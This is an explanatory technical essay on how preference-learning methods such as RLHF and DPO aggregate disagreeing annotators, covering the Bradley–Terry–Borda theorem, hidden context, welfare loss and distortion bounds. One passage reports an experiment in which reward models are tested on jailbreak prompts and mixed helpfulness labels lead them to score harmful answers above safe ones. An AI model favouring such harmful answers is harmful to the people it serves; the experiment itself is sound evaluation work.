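# Implicit normative commitments in preference-learning algorithms

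## What does a preference-learning algorithm decide when people disagree?

Preference learning trains a language model on people's choices between its answers. A person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and an algorithm turns many thousands of these choices into a training signal. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to state as a rule, such as tact or the right amount of detail. It is one of several kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on web text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists it alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Training on checkable problems has recently taken a growing share of the computing, but it is of little use where there is no solution to check.

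Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known preference-learning method, usually trains a single model for all users on the judgments of people who often disagree. The algorithm has to turn these conflicting judgments into a single ranking of responses. Engineers choose how it does this, usually for engineering reasons.

### The standard pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an approach that later work followed. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators to judge which responses to a prompt were better. An annotator ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and the team split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses yielded 36 comparisons. To save money, the team assigned most comparisons to just one annotator each. The annotators who produced the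 training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Some teams record how strongly people prefer one response over another. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, running from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other. Lambert notes that the developers reduced these ratings to a win or loss before training.

Developers then pool the labels. If several annotators have labelled the same pair, developers can keep only the majority label or use every label as a separate training example. Either way, the training data normally doesn't show who gave each label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, which covers anything that affects a comparison but isn't given to the learning algorithm. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions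 chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The trained chatbot therefore mentions the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

Developers then fit a reward model to the pooled comparisons. This is a function r that gives each response a score, and the standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

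P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Only the gap between two scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. With equal scores, each option has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 0.2 gives the higher-scored option about a 55% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Fitting adjusts r to minimize the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). If the data held just one pair and 55% of annotators preferred a to b, the loss would be 0.55 × −log σ(d) + 0.45 × −log σ(−d), where d = r(a) − r(b). This is smallest when σ(d) = 0.55, which is a gap of about 0.2.

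Last comes the training of the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution π over responses to a prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt and y a response drawn from π. The reference policy π_ref is the model as it stood before preference training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving, so a small β means a weak penalty. (Notation varies: Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, use β for the inverse.) The penalty has a practical purpose, since a reward model is only trustworthy near the kind of text on which developers fitted it. It also makes the outcome depend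 on what the model already tended to write.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed an alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and the penalty, and in theory it optimises the same objective.

### One prompt, three responses, a hundred annotators

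Suppose 100 annotators each rank three candidate responses to the same prompt. A is a short answer, B is a long one, and C is the same as B but with a clumsy opening sentence. The 55 annotators who prefer brevity rank A over B over C, and the 45 who prefer detail rank B over C over A. All 100 rank B above C because of the clumsy sentence.

| Contest | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
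| A against B | 55 | 45 |
| A against C | 55 | 45 |
| B against C | 100 | 0 |

Every annotator here is consistent and no comparisons are missing, so careless labelling and incomplete data cannot explain the result. The remaining question is how to turn these numbers into a ranking. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision, has many methods for doing this, four of which recur in work on preference learning.

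The Borda score of a response is its average win rate against the other responses in the comparison. In an election with three candidates, this amounts to giving two points for first place, one for second and none for third. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. There may not be one, because majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even when each voter's own ranking is consistent. The Copeland rule ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. It always produces a ranking, though sometimes with ties, and it counts a win by a single vote the same as a unanimous win.

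Utilitarian welfare is the average utility a response gives people. It can't be calculated from the table above, because rankings show which responses people prefer but not how strongly they prefer them. It also doesn't depend on how utility is distributed. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, a response worth 2 to everyone ties with a response worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half.

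When people disagree, the outcome can depend on the rule used to combine their preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three candidates, and three reputable rules each pick a different winner from the same ballots. Borda puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and recounts, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which here resolves a cycle of majorities by ignoring the narrowest one, puts B first. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, draws the natural conclusion that choosing the rule is already a value judgment.

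People who fit a reward model are using a voting rule, though few of them think of themselves as choosing one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by Borda score.

### Noise, or people who want different things?

One reply is that annotators are more like measuring instruments than voters. On this view, each response has one true quality score, each annotator reads it with some error, and the reward model recovers the true score by averaging out the errors. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as the working assumption of RLHF methods. It is sensible for some questions. If people disagree about whether a historical date is right, asking more of them will generally give a more accurate answer, and a literature on "epistemic democracy" studies voting as a way to settle facts.

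If we treat disagreement as noise, the 55–45 split between A and B means that A is slightly better and the 45 people who chose B made an error. The split could also mean that 55 people want one thing and 45 want another. Collecting more labels would reduce error, but it would only measure the size of a real division more precisely.

Votes on a single pair of responses cannot show whether people disagree with each other or are each inconsistent. A hundred people who each pick response A 55% of the time produce, on average, the same tally as 55 people who always pick A and 45 who always pick B. Telling these cases apart requires asking the same person more than once, which a dataset with one anonymous label per comparison does not allow.

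No single scale with Bradley–Terry noise could have produced the votes in the full table. Score gaps add up under the Bradley–Terry model, so if A narrowly beats B, and B beats C every time, then A should beat C nearly every time, but A beats C only 55–45. The fitting procedure will still return a score for each response (given the usual small penalty on extreme scores, since a 100–0 result would otherwise push one gap towards infinity), and you can't tell from the scores alone that the model's assumption has failed.

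Real annotators look more like the two camps than the noise reading allows, though not uniformly so. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. After setting aside pairs on which everyone was indifferent or nearly so, they found annotators choosing opposite winners in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each:

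| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Sorting the disagreements took judgment, and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other on how to do it. Even so, error accounts for too few of the disagreements to justify, by itself, treating disagreement as noise. Most of the disagreements in the table are about taste rather than ethics. That lowers the stakes of many of them, but someone who wanted a short answer and gets a long one has still lost out to someone else.

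*Hidden Consensus* (2026) traces the idea that disagreement may carry information to 2015 research on text annotation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that both readings assume too much, because some labels express no preference and others express preferences about different things. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer a question on which they have no opinion, and answer it differently a few months later. Annotators can also interpret the same question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive. In the paper's analysis, dropping the least consistent annotators reversed the majority judgment on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

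This is a fair warning against treating every disagreement as a clash of values, but the problem of aggregation remains. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some preferences are genuine and that these can conflict. Using a filter that flips nearly a fifth of verdicts is also a way of deciding whose labels count.

### A working test

An implicit normative commitment is a way of settling conflicts between people that follows from a technical choice and that nobody stated or argued for. The idea is related to, but narrower than, the philosopher Iason Gabriel's thesis that the normative and technical parts of alignment are connected. It needs a test, because otherwise it would cover every technical choice. A choice between two options passes the test if both are technically sound, they favour different people when given the same data, and predictive accuracy alone does not determine which to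 use.

Many design choices in preference learning are not normative. For example, a learning rate so high that training never converges is bad for everyone, so lowering it doesn't favor one person's preferences over another's. But the way labels are weighted can favor some annotators. The usual loss weights every comparison equally, so an annotator who labels twice as many prompts has roughly twice the influence. An alternative is to give each annotator equal weight. Both options are easy to implement and statistically defensible, but if the faster annotators prefer shorter responses, the choice between the options helps one group at the expense of the other.

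Predicting preferences more accurately would not settle what a model should write when people disagree. Reward models in the InstructGPT project correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other annotators. In the three-response example, even a perfect predictor would reproduce the known fact that 55 of 100 people prefer A to B, without determining what the model should write for all 100. Measuring accuracy also requires a target, and a developer who scores predictions against majority verdicts has already pooled the annotators differently from one who scores them against individual labels.

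There is some evidence that how training handles disagreement changes what a model does. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment with 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people, in which training that preserved disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than training on majority votes. This shows a difference in behaviour, but a toxicity score does not measure which of the 1,095 people got more of what they wanted.

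Ouyang and colleagues had annotators prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when judging the finished models. This was an explicit normative decision, so readers can argue with it. Their loss function makes another decision implicitly, by giving no extra weight to the preferences of a minority group when a text mainly affects that group. Yet they warn in the same paper that following the average annotator may be wrong in such cases, and that the group's preferences might deserve extra weight.

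## Why does a Bradley–Terry reward model rank responses by Borda score?

According to the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues, under idealised conditions the fitted scores of any two candidate responses a and b satisfy

r(a) > r(b) exactly when Borda(a) > Borda(b),

where the Borda score is a response's average win rate against the other candidates. Annotators don't have to behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes for this to hold. Whatever the votes look like, the scores come out in Borda order.

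### The proof

The steps below follow a short proof by Halpern and colleagues, simplified to the case where every pair of candidates comes up equally often. Write p(a, b) for the share of annotators who prefer a to b. The pair a, b contributes

−p(a, b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(b, a) · log σ(r(b) − r(a))

to the loss. To find the best scores, differentiate with respect to r(a). The slope of the logistic function is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), which makes most of the terms cancel and leaves

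σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b).

This is the win rate that the model predicts for a against b, minus the actual one. Adding up over all the other candidates gives the derivative of the whole loss, which is zero at the minimum. So

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b), with both sums over every b other than a.

Now divide both sides by the number of other candidates. The right side becomes the Borda score of a, and the left side becomes a's average predicted win rate. The fit therefore gets every response's average exactly right, even if it gets the individual contests wrong. (The loss is convex, so scores at which all the derivatives are zero do minimise it.)

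It remains to show that a higher average goes with a higher score. There is a small obstacle, because the sum for a leaves out a while the sum for b leaves out b. Adding a comparison of each response with itself, scored as a tie, puts ½ on both sides and removes the difference. The left side is then the same function for every response,

f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)), summed over all candidates c,

evaluated at that response's own score. Every term rises with t, so f is strictly increasing, and the response with the higher score must have the higher Borda score. The usual penalty on extreme scores adds a term λt to f. That term also rises with t, so the order of the scores still matches the Borda order.

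Rewriting the loss shows how much of the voting record the fit ignores. Since −log σ(r(a) − r(b)) equals log(e^r(a) + e^r(b)) − r(a), the total loss is

Σ log(e^r(a) + e^r(b)) − Σ r(a) · W(a),

where the first sum runs over pairs, the second runs over responses, and W(a) is the sum of a's win rates. The votes enter only through these totals. Two groups of annotators with the same totals produce the same reward model, however differently they voted on particular pairs.

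### The short answer and the long one

In the example with three responses, the short answer A wins 55% of its comparisons on average, the long answer B wins 72.5%, and C, the long answer with a clumsy opening, wins 22.5%. If A's score is set to 0, the fitted scores are about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C.

| Contest | Annotators who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
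| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The equations from the proof check out. For A, the predictions add up to 0.37 + 0.73 = 1.10, and so do the votes, 0.55 + 0.55. For B both sums are 1.45, and for C both are 0.45. The model misses each contest by about 18 percentage points, but for every response the two misses cancel. (The scores stay finite here even without a penalty, despite the unanimous vote for B over C, because C sometimes beats A and A sometimes beats B.)

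B ranks first although 55 of the 100 annotators prefer A to B. Suppose a second group's votes matched the model's predictions, so that 63 of 100 preferred B to A. Their totals would also be 1.10, 1.45 and 0.45. Both groups would produce the same reward model, so its scores can't be used to tell whether most annotators preferred B to A.

Whether the model's ranking predicts the choices best depends on how one measures prediction. Ranking A first correctly predicts 210 of the 300 choices in the table, while ranking B first predicts only 200. But the logistic loss is lower with B first, at 0.57 per comparison against 0.59 for the best fit that scores A at least as high as B. This is because the loss depends on how confident a prediction is as well as which side it picks, and raising B's score allows a more confident prediction in the unanimous contest.

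The data do not determine the choice of rule either. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda is the only rule awarding points by rank that can be computed from pairwise win rates alone. But the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head victories, also needs only those win rates, and it puts A first. Both methods are sound, but in this example Borda's ranking favors the 45 and Copeland's favors the 55.

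### Four sources of hidden context

The proof holds regardless of what determines p(a, b), so Siththaranjan and colleagues can write utility as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. The win rate p(a, b) is then the probability that u(a, z) exceeds u(b, z) for a random draw of z, with ties counting half.

They describe four things that z might be. It may be the annotator's identity, as in the brevity example. It may be the objective, if some labels record which response is more helpful and others record which is less harmful. It may be something the annotator can observe and the model can't, such as the day of the week, if people's preferences vary with it. Or it may be noise in the judgment of one person, who has a settled opinion of each response but misjudges it by a random amount each time.

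The fit pools all four sources of hidden context in the same way. This does no harm when noise is the only source and affects every response alike, because the Borda order then matches the order of underlying quality. With the other sources, pooling can amount to an unintended vote among people or among instructions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues demonstrated such a vote between instructions with a public Anthropic dataset in which some comparisons concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. In the original data, the prompt usually revealed which instruction applied, so they strengthened the conflict by having GPT-3.5 relabel half the comparisons under the opposite instruction. They then tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for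 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. Mixing in helpfulness labels can therefore make a reward model favor harmful answers more often, but because of the relabeling, 25.1% is not an estimate for reward models in ordinary use.

### From chess tournaments to chatbots

In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for rating chess players that used the formula now named after Bradley and Terry. His paper appeared in English in 2001 as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*. If every player meets every other equally often, organisers can rank them by games won, counting a draw as half a win. Zermelo pointed out that this fails completely when a tournament breaks off early and some people have played more games than others. He instead gave each player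 a strength, used the formula to connect strengths to results, and chose the strengths that made the observed results most probable. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Bradley and Terry rediscovered the formula independently in 1952.

Zermelo also proved that in a complete tournament the fitted strengths rank the players in the same order as their total scores. In *Introductory note to 1928*, a commentary on the paper, the statistician Mark Glickman notes that Lester Ford derived this result again in 1957, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's work. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) connected the method with voting in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*. Halpern and colleagues credit them with the version closest to the modern theorem, which Siththaranjan and colleagues then applied to RLHF.

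The result means something different when it is applied to annotators' preferences instead of chess games. Halpern and colleagues note that most earlier statements of the result assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true. A chess player plausibly has a strength, and the number of games they win is evidence about it, but when annotators want different things, a response's total wins are just a count of votes.

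Glickman notes that Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber proved in 1963 that, among models of this general form, only the logistic one always gives a fitted order that matches the order of total scores. The proof above uses the logistic curve in the cancellation that left a plain difference between predicted and actual win rates. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927 using the normal curve. With that curve, the difference keeps an extra factor, which is larger for lopsided predictions than for close ones, so the fit matches weighted totals instead of plain ones. Glickman also notes that Zermelo simply asserted the logistic form. Reward modelling has inherited that form, along with the Borda aggregation it produces.

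### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that every p(a, b) is known, which would take unlimited data. It also assumes that each response's score can change independently, whereas a real reward model is a neural network in which changing the score of one text also changes the scores of similar texts. Finally, it assumes that the way pairs are chosen for comparison stays fixed. In the general version, both responses are drawn from the same fixed distribution, and the Borda score weights each rival by how often it appears. A win rate of 72.5% is therefore relative to a particular pool of responses, and the ranking can change if the pool does.

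Unlimited data is the mildest of these conditions, at least when there are few candidates. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds the error in a response's observed win rate when n people each label d pairs. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Raising d helps only up to a point, because a few people answering many questions are still a small sample of the population. The bound is weaker when some responses rarely appear in the pairs.

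*Aggregation* also lists the condition that the Bradley–Terry model is correctly specified, which is stricter than the ranking requires. The running example badly violates the model, yet its scores still follow the Borda order. If the model did hold, the score order, the Borda order and the majority's choice in every pair would agree, so it would not matter which rule the developers had adopted.

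### Why DPO gives the same order

DPO has no separate reward model, but the theorem carries over in the idealised case. The policy that maximises the standard objective has the form

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β).

Solving for the score gives r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant cancels because only gaps between scores matter. If the policy is free to assign any probabilities, each possible set of scores corresponds to some policy, so DPO minimises the same function as before. The ratio π(y) / π_ref(y), the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of each response, therefore follows Borda order.

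*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda score when the responses come from a fixed distribution. It also notes that a related method, identity preference optimization, explicitly optimizes the average win rate. Dropping the reward model therefore doesn't avoid the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces an explicit reward with an implicit one and still has no theory of whose preferences count.

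The ratio of a response's probability after DPO to its probability under the reference policy follows the order of the Borda scores, but it isn't proportional to them, although *Aggregation* states that it is. With β = 1 in the running example, B's ratio is about 1.7 (e^0.53) times A's, while B's Borda score is only about 1.3 times A's. The response with the largest ratio also isn't necessarily the one the model will write most often, because B can have the largest ratio and still be rare if the reference policy almost never produced it.

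### Broad acceptability and blandness

A response gets a high Borda score by being acceptable to many people in many comparisons. In the example, 45 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues say the rule favours broad acceptability over deep support or winning particular contests. The rule tends to pick a compromise and rank polarising responses lower.

A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how large that penalty can be. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued options below 0.8 at their number, while half the people valued options from 0.8 up at double their number and the other half valued them at zero. By the Borda formula, an option just below 0.8 wins about 90% of its comparisons and one at 0.8 wins about 45%, although their average values are practically the same. The scores the researchers learned from simulated comparisons closely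 followed the Borda curve, including this drop.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats this tendency as a defect. In its example, three of five people rank blue first, red second and green last, and the other two rank red first, green second and blue last. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although a majority ranks blue first. The paper calls this counterintuitive. But everyone ranks red first or second, while two of the five people rank blue last, so someone looking for an option that the whole group can accept might well pick red.

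In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, the economist Eric Maskin offers a more principled defence. Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem founded modern social choice theory, required that the collective ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. Maskin argues that this is too strict because it prevents a rule from accounting for how intense people's preferences are. He relaxes the requirement just enough to allow for intensity, and proves that Borda is the only rule that satisfies the relaxed version along with several other standard conditions. *Aggregation* explains that the relaxed version lets a rule consider how many options a person places between the two. In the running example, the 55 who prefer A put B immediately below it, which gives A an advantage of 55 points. The 45 who prefer B put C in between, which gives B an advantage of 90.

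The strength of this defence depends on the options in between. C is the long answer with a clumsy first sentence, so its position between B and A is hardly any evidence of how much the 45 care about detail. Without C, A would win 55–45. Intermediate options are better evidence of intensity when they differ in ways people care about, and the standard pipeline doesn't ensure that the sampled responses do.

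Halpern and colleagues also relay the classic complaint that Borda can rank bland options with wide but mild approval above distinctive ones that some people strongly support and others strongly oppose. Suppose half the annotators find a joke very funny and the other half find it tasteless. The joke will win about half its comparisons and rank below a pleasant reply that most people put near the top. That may be right for a customer-service bot, but it is a poor way to choose a comedy sketch, and the standard loss applies the same rule to both.

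Borda can depart from the majority only within limits. Borda scores always average one half. A response that beats every other head to head must score above one half, so it can't finish last, and one that loses every contest must score below one half, so it can't finish first. With only two responses, there is no compromise to find and Borda is the same as majority rule, so it doesn't protect the low-income students in the Pell Grant example.

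Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues regard as a key implication of their theorem. Suppose 36 of the 55 people who like brevity claimed to prefer the clumsy C to B. B's total would fall from 1.45 to 1.09, just below A's 1.10, and A, the short answer, would come first. Contractors who see one pair at a time without knowing the other votes could hardly plan this. An organised group of users could do it more easily through the feedback button on a product they all use.

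## What happens to how strongly people care?

A comparison label records which of two responses an annotator preferred, but not how strongly. The Pell Grant example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how this can be a problem. Suppose 80% of a college-admissions chatbot's customers come from high-income families, and reading a paragraph about the grant lowers each one's utility by 0.05 units. The other 20% gain 1 unit each, because the paragraph tells them how they could afford college. Including the paragraph raises average utility by 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16. But the response without it wins the vote 80–20, so a reward model fitted to those votes scores that response higher.

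Numerical ratings would avoid this loss, but the standard pipeline uses only which option wins each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people report their utilities and developers fit a score to the reports by least squares, the score converges to average utility, whatever the hidden context.

### Borda averages percentiles

Consider one annotator who always chooses the response they value more. For this person, a response's win rate against randomly drawn rivals is the share of rivals that they value less, with ties counting half. That is the response's percentile in the person's own ranking. Averaging over everyone gives an identity that Siththaranjan and colleagues prove:

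Borda(a) = E_z[F_z(u(a, z))],

where u(a, z) is the utility of response a to person z, and F_z turns a utility into a percentile among the candidate responses. Utilitarian welfare is E_z[u(a, z)]. The only difference is that Borda converts each person's utility into a percentile before taking the average.

Converting utilities to percentiles removes differences of scale between people. If two people rank the responses the same way, but one cares ten times as much about every response, their percentiles are identical. The conversion also shrinks differences between responses at the extremes of one person's ranking. If someone's utilities for the candidate responses follow a normal distribution, improving a response from average to one standard deviation above average moves it from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Improving it from two standard deviations above average to three is worth just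 as much to the person, but moves it only about two percentile points. Similarly, a disastrous response scores barely lower than a bad one.

An example in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, by Ali Shirali and colleagues, shows the effect on summaries of different lengths. There are three equally common types of user:

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
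| Wants brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda score, because two of the three types prefer it to a short summary and two prefer it to a long one. The first two types each lose 3 units of utility when they get the medium summary instead of their favourite, while the third type gains only 1.

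Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which Borda and average utility produce the same ranking. Each person's utility for a response is its average utility plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent across responses and all follow the same distribution, then the two rankings match, given a mild technical condition, because a response with a higher average utility wins more often against any rival than a response with a lower one.

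Random errors of judgment might satisfy this condition, but differences in what people want usually don't. Someone who likes the short answer A more than most people do will probably like the long answer B less, so the deviations aren't independent. They also don't all follow one distribution, since customers' opinions of a paragraph about the Pell Grant vary far more than their opinions of a greeting.

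### The same votes, opposite welfare

A better algorithm could not recover the missing information from the same votes. Here are two sets of utilities for the running example, in which 55 annotators prefer the short answer A and 45 prefer the long answer B. C is the clumsy version of B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile I: the 55 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Profile I: the 45 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Profile I: average** | 0.55 | 0.945 | 0.845 |
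| Profile II: the 55 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Profile II: the 45 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Profile II: average** | 0.595 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

In Profile I, the 55 would be nearly as happy with a long answer as with a short one, while the 45 get nothing from a short one. In Profile II, the 55 badly want a short answer and the 45 don't much like any of the three. In both profiles, the 55 rank the answers A, B, C and the 45 rank them B, C, A, so the comparisons are the same. An algorithm that picks B gets the highest average in Profile I but less than a third of the highest average in Profile II. One that picks A gets the highest average in Profile II but only 58% of the highest in Profile I.

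Profile II also shows that Borda can disagree with average utility without a majority outvoting people with more at stake. The majority favours the response with the higher average utility in all three contests, but Borda still ranks B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

They also prove a general impossibility theorem. For any algorithm that receives unlimited comparisons of every pair and deterministically returns a score for each response, there is some population for which the scores rank the responses differently from their average utilities. The theorem assumes that people always choose the response they value more, but Halpern and colleagues explain that the problem persists when choices are noisy. It disappears only if the probability of choosing a response is a linear function of the utility gap, and the Bradley–Terry curve isn't linear.

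The logistic function σ is close to linear for small utility gaps, though, so noisy choices carry some information about intensity. Suppose each person chooses a over b with probability σ(η · (u(a) − u(b))), where η, the choice sharpness, measures how reliably they pick what they value more. When η times the gap is small, this probability is roughly ½ + (η/4) · (u(a) − u(b)). Averaging over people then gives a win rate that depends only on the difference in average utility, so Borda ranks responses by welfare. People who care more choose more consistently, and so have more effect on the win rate. With a large η, however, even moderate preferences produce almost perfectly consistent choices, so stronger preferences can't have much more effect.

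### How much average utility can a method lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang calculate how bad the loss can get. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each user follows their own Bradley–Terry model with the same sharpness η (β in the paper), and that the number of users is unlimited. They measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves, so a perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

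They prove that if each user contributes one comparison and there are many candidate responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large.

The proof uses a small group with a lot at stake. When η = 4.6, a user prefers a worthless response to a perfect one only 1% of the time. Suppose 10% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 90% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.048. The small group votes for the special response 99% of the time. The large group votes against it about 55% of the time, which brings its overall win rate down to 50%. The other responses also tie with one another. Because every comparison splits evenly, the data can't identify the special response, even though its average utility is 0.1 and that of the others is 0.043.

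With more than one comparison per user, the same bound applies to Borda and any other method that rarely picks a response that loses every majority contest. The table shows Gölz and colleagues' lower bound on distortion for any method and their upper bound for Borda.

| η | How often a user picks the worst response over the best | Lower bound for any method | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
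| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

A given win rate can come from a few people with large utility gaps or from many people with small ones, and the formula above limits how much this ambiguity can matter. The proof for Borda compares its winner with the best response indirectly, through the other responses in the pool, so the factor in that formula enters twice. Borda's upper bound is therefore the square of the lower bound for any method. Its true worst case lies between about η and order η², at least for large η. Nash learning from human feedback, a proposed replacement for RLHF, achieves the lower bound exactly.

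These results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could be about η times worse for the average user than another model on the list.

So far the policy has been free to move any distance from the reference policy. When a limit on the KL divergence restricts this movement, the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with η. An example based on their proof has three responses, X, Y and Z, with η = 4.6. Of the users, 96.5% value Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0, while the other 3.5% value Y at 1 and the rest at 0. If nearly all the comparisons involve Z, then X and Y both lose almost every time, but Y wins slightly more often than X (4.4% against 4.3%) because the 3.5% strongly prefer it to Z. The reward model therefore scores Y above X, even though X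 is worth 0.21 on average and Y only 0.035.

This would do no harm if the policy could write Z, which has both the highest score and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy almost never writes Z and splits its probability between X and Y. The KL limit then keeps Z rare, and training moves nearly all the probability to Y, so users get about a sixth of the average utility that X would have given them. In a version of the same example at η = 10, average utility is lower by a factor of more than 600.

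The example needs a large mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the reference policy writes. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. It analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, meaning that developers cap extreme scores. In a representative case, the distortion is roughly proportional to η times B, where B is a bound on the logarithm of the mismatch. If the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, the distortion is of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The exponential result is therefore a reason to worry about old or borrowed comparison data more than about RLHF in general.

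Even the milder bounds describe the worst population that the assumptions allow, and give little information about a typical one. *Optimal Voting* (2026) studies average cases and gives a more favourable picture of rules like Borda. It shows that with very many voters, the rule that maximises expected welfare always awards a fixed number of points for each rank. For utilitarian welfare, the right number of points for a rank depends on how much utility voters typically get from an option they put there. If each voter's utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, these typical values are equally spaced, so the best rule is Borda. In experiments with more structured preferences, where people favour options close to their own position in a space, other points scales did better.

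A bound on average utility also doesn't protect any particular group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the population as a whole but not its subgroups. A chatbot could give its users a high average utility and still fail nearly all of its low-income users if there were few enough of them.

Finally, a ratio of utilities depends on where zero is. In the example with the special response, the averages are 0.1 and 0.043, a ratio of 2.3. Adding 1 to every utility would leave every choice and every difference in welfare the same, but the ratio would fall to about 1.05. A utility of zero must be worth nothing for a distortion of 2.3 to mean that people get less than half of what they could have had.

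### What developers would have to ask

Shirali and colleagues examine how much developers need to know about annotators to train a policy on average utility. They prove that the ranking by average utility can't be learned in general from anonymous labels. The smallest addition they consider is linking two labels from the same person.

This helps because DPO in effect treats the average of many people's choice probabilities as if it were the choice probability of one average person. The two differ because the Bradley–Terry function is nonlinear, and the main part of the error is proportional to how much people's utility gaps vary. Linking each person's labels makes that variation measurable, because individuals answer consistently in a divided population but not in an undecided one. Shirali and colleagues use the estimated variation to correct the DPO loss, though only approximately. In a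 small simulation with three types of user, standard DPO settled on compromise responses, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average utility.

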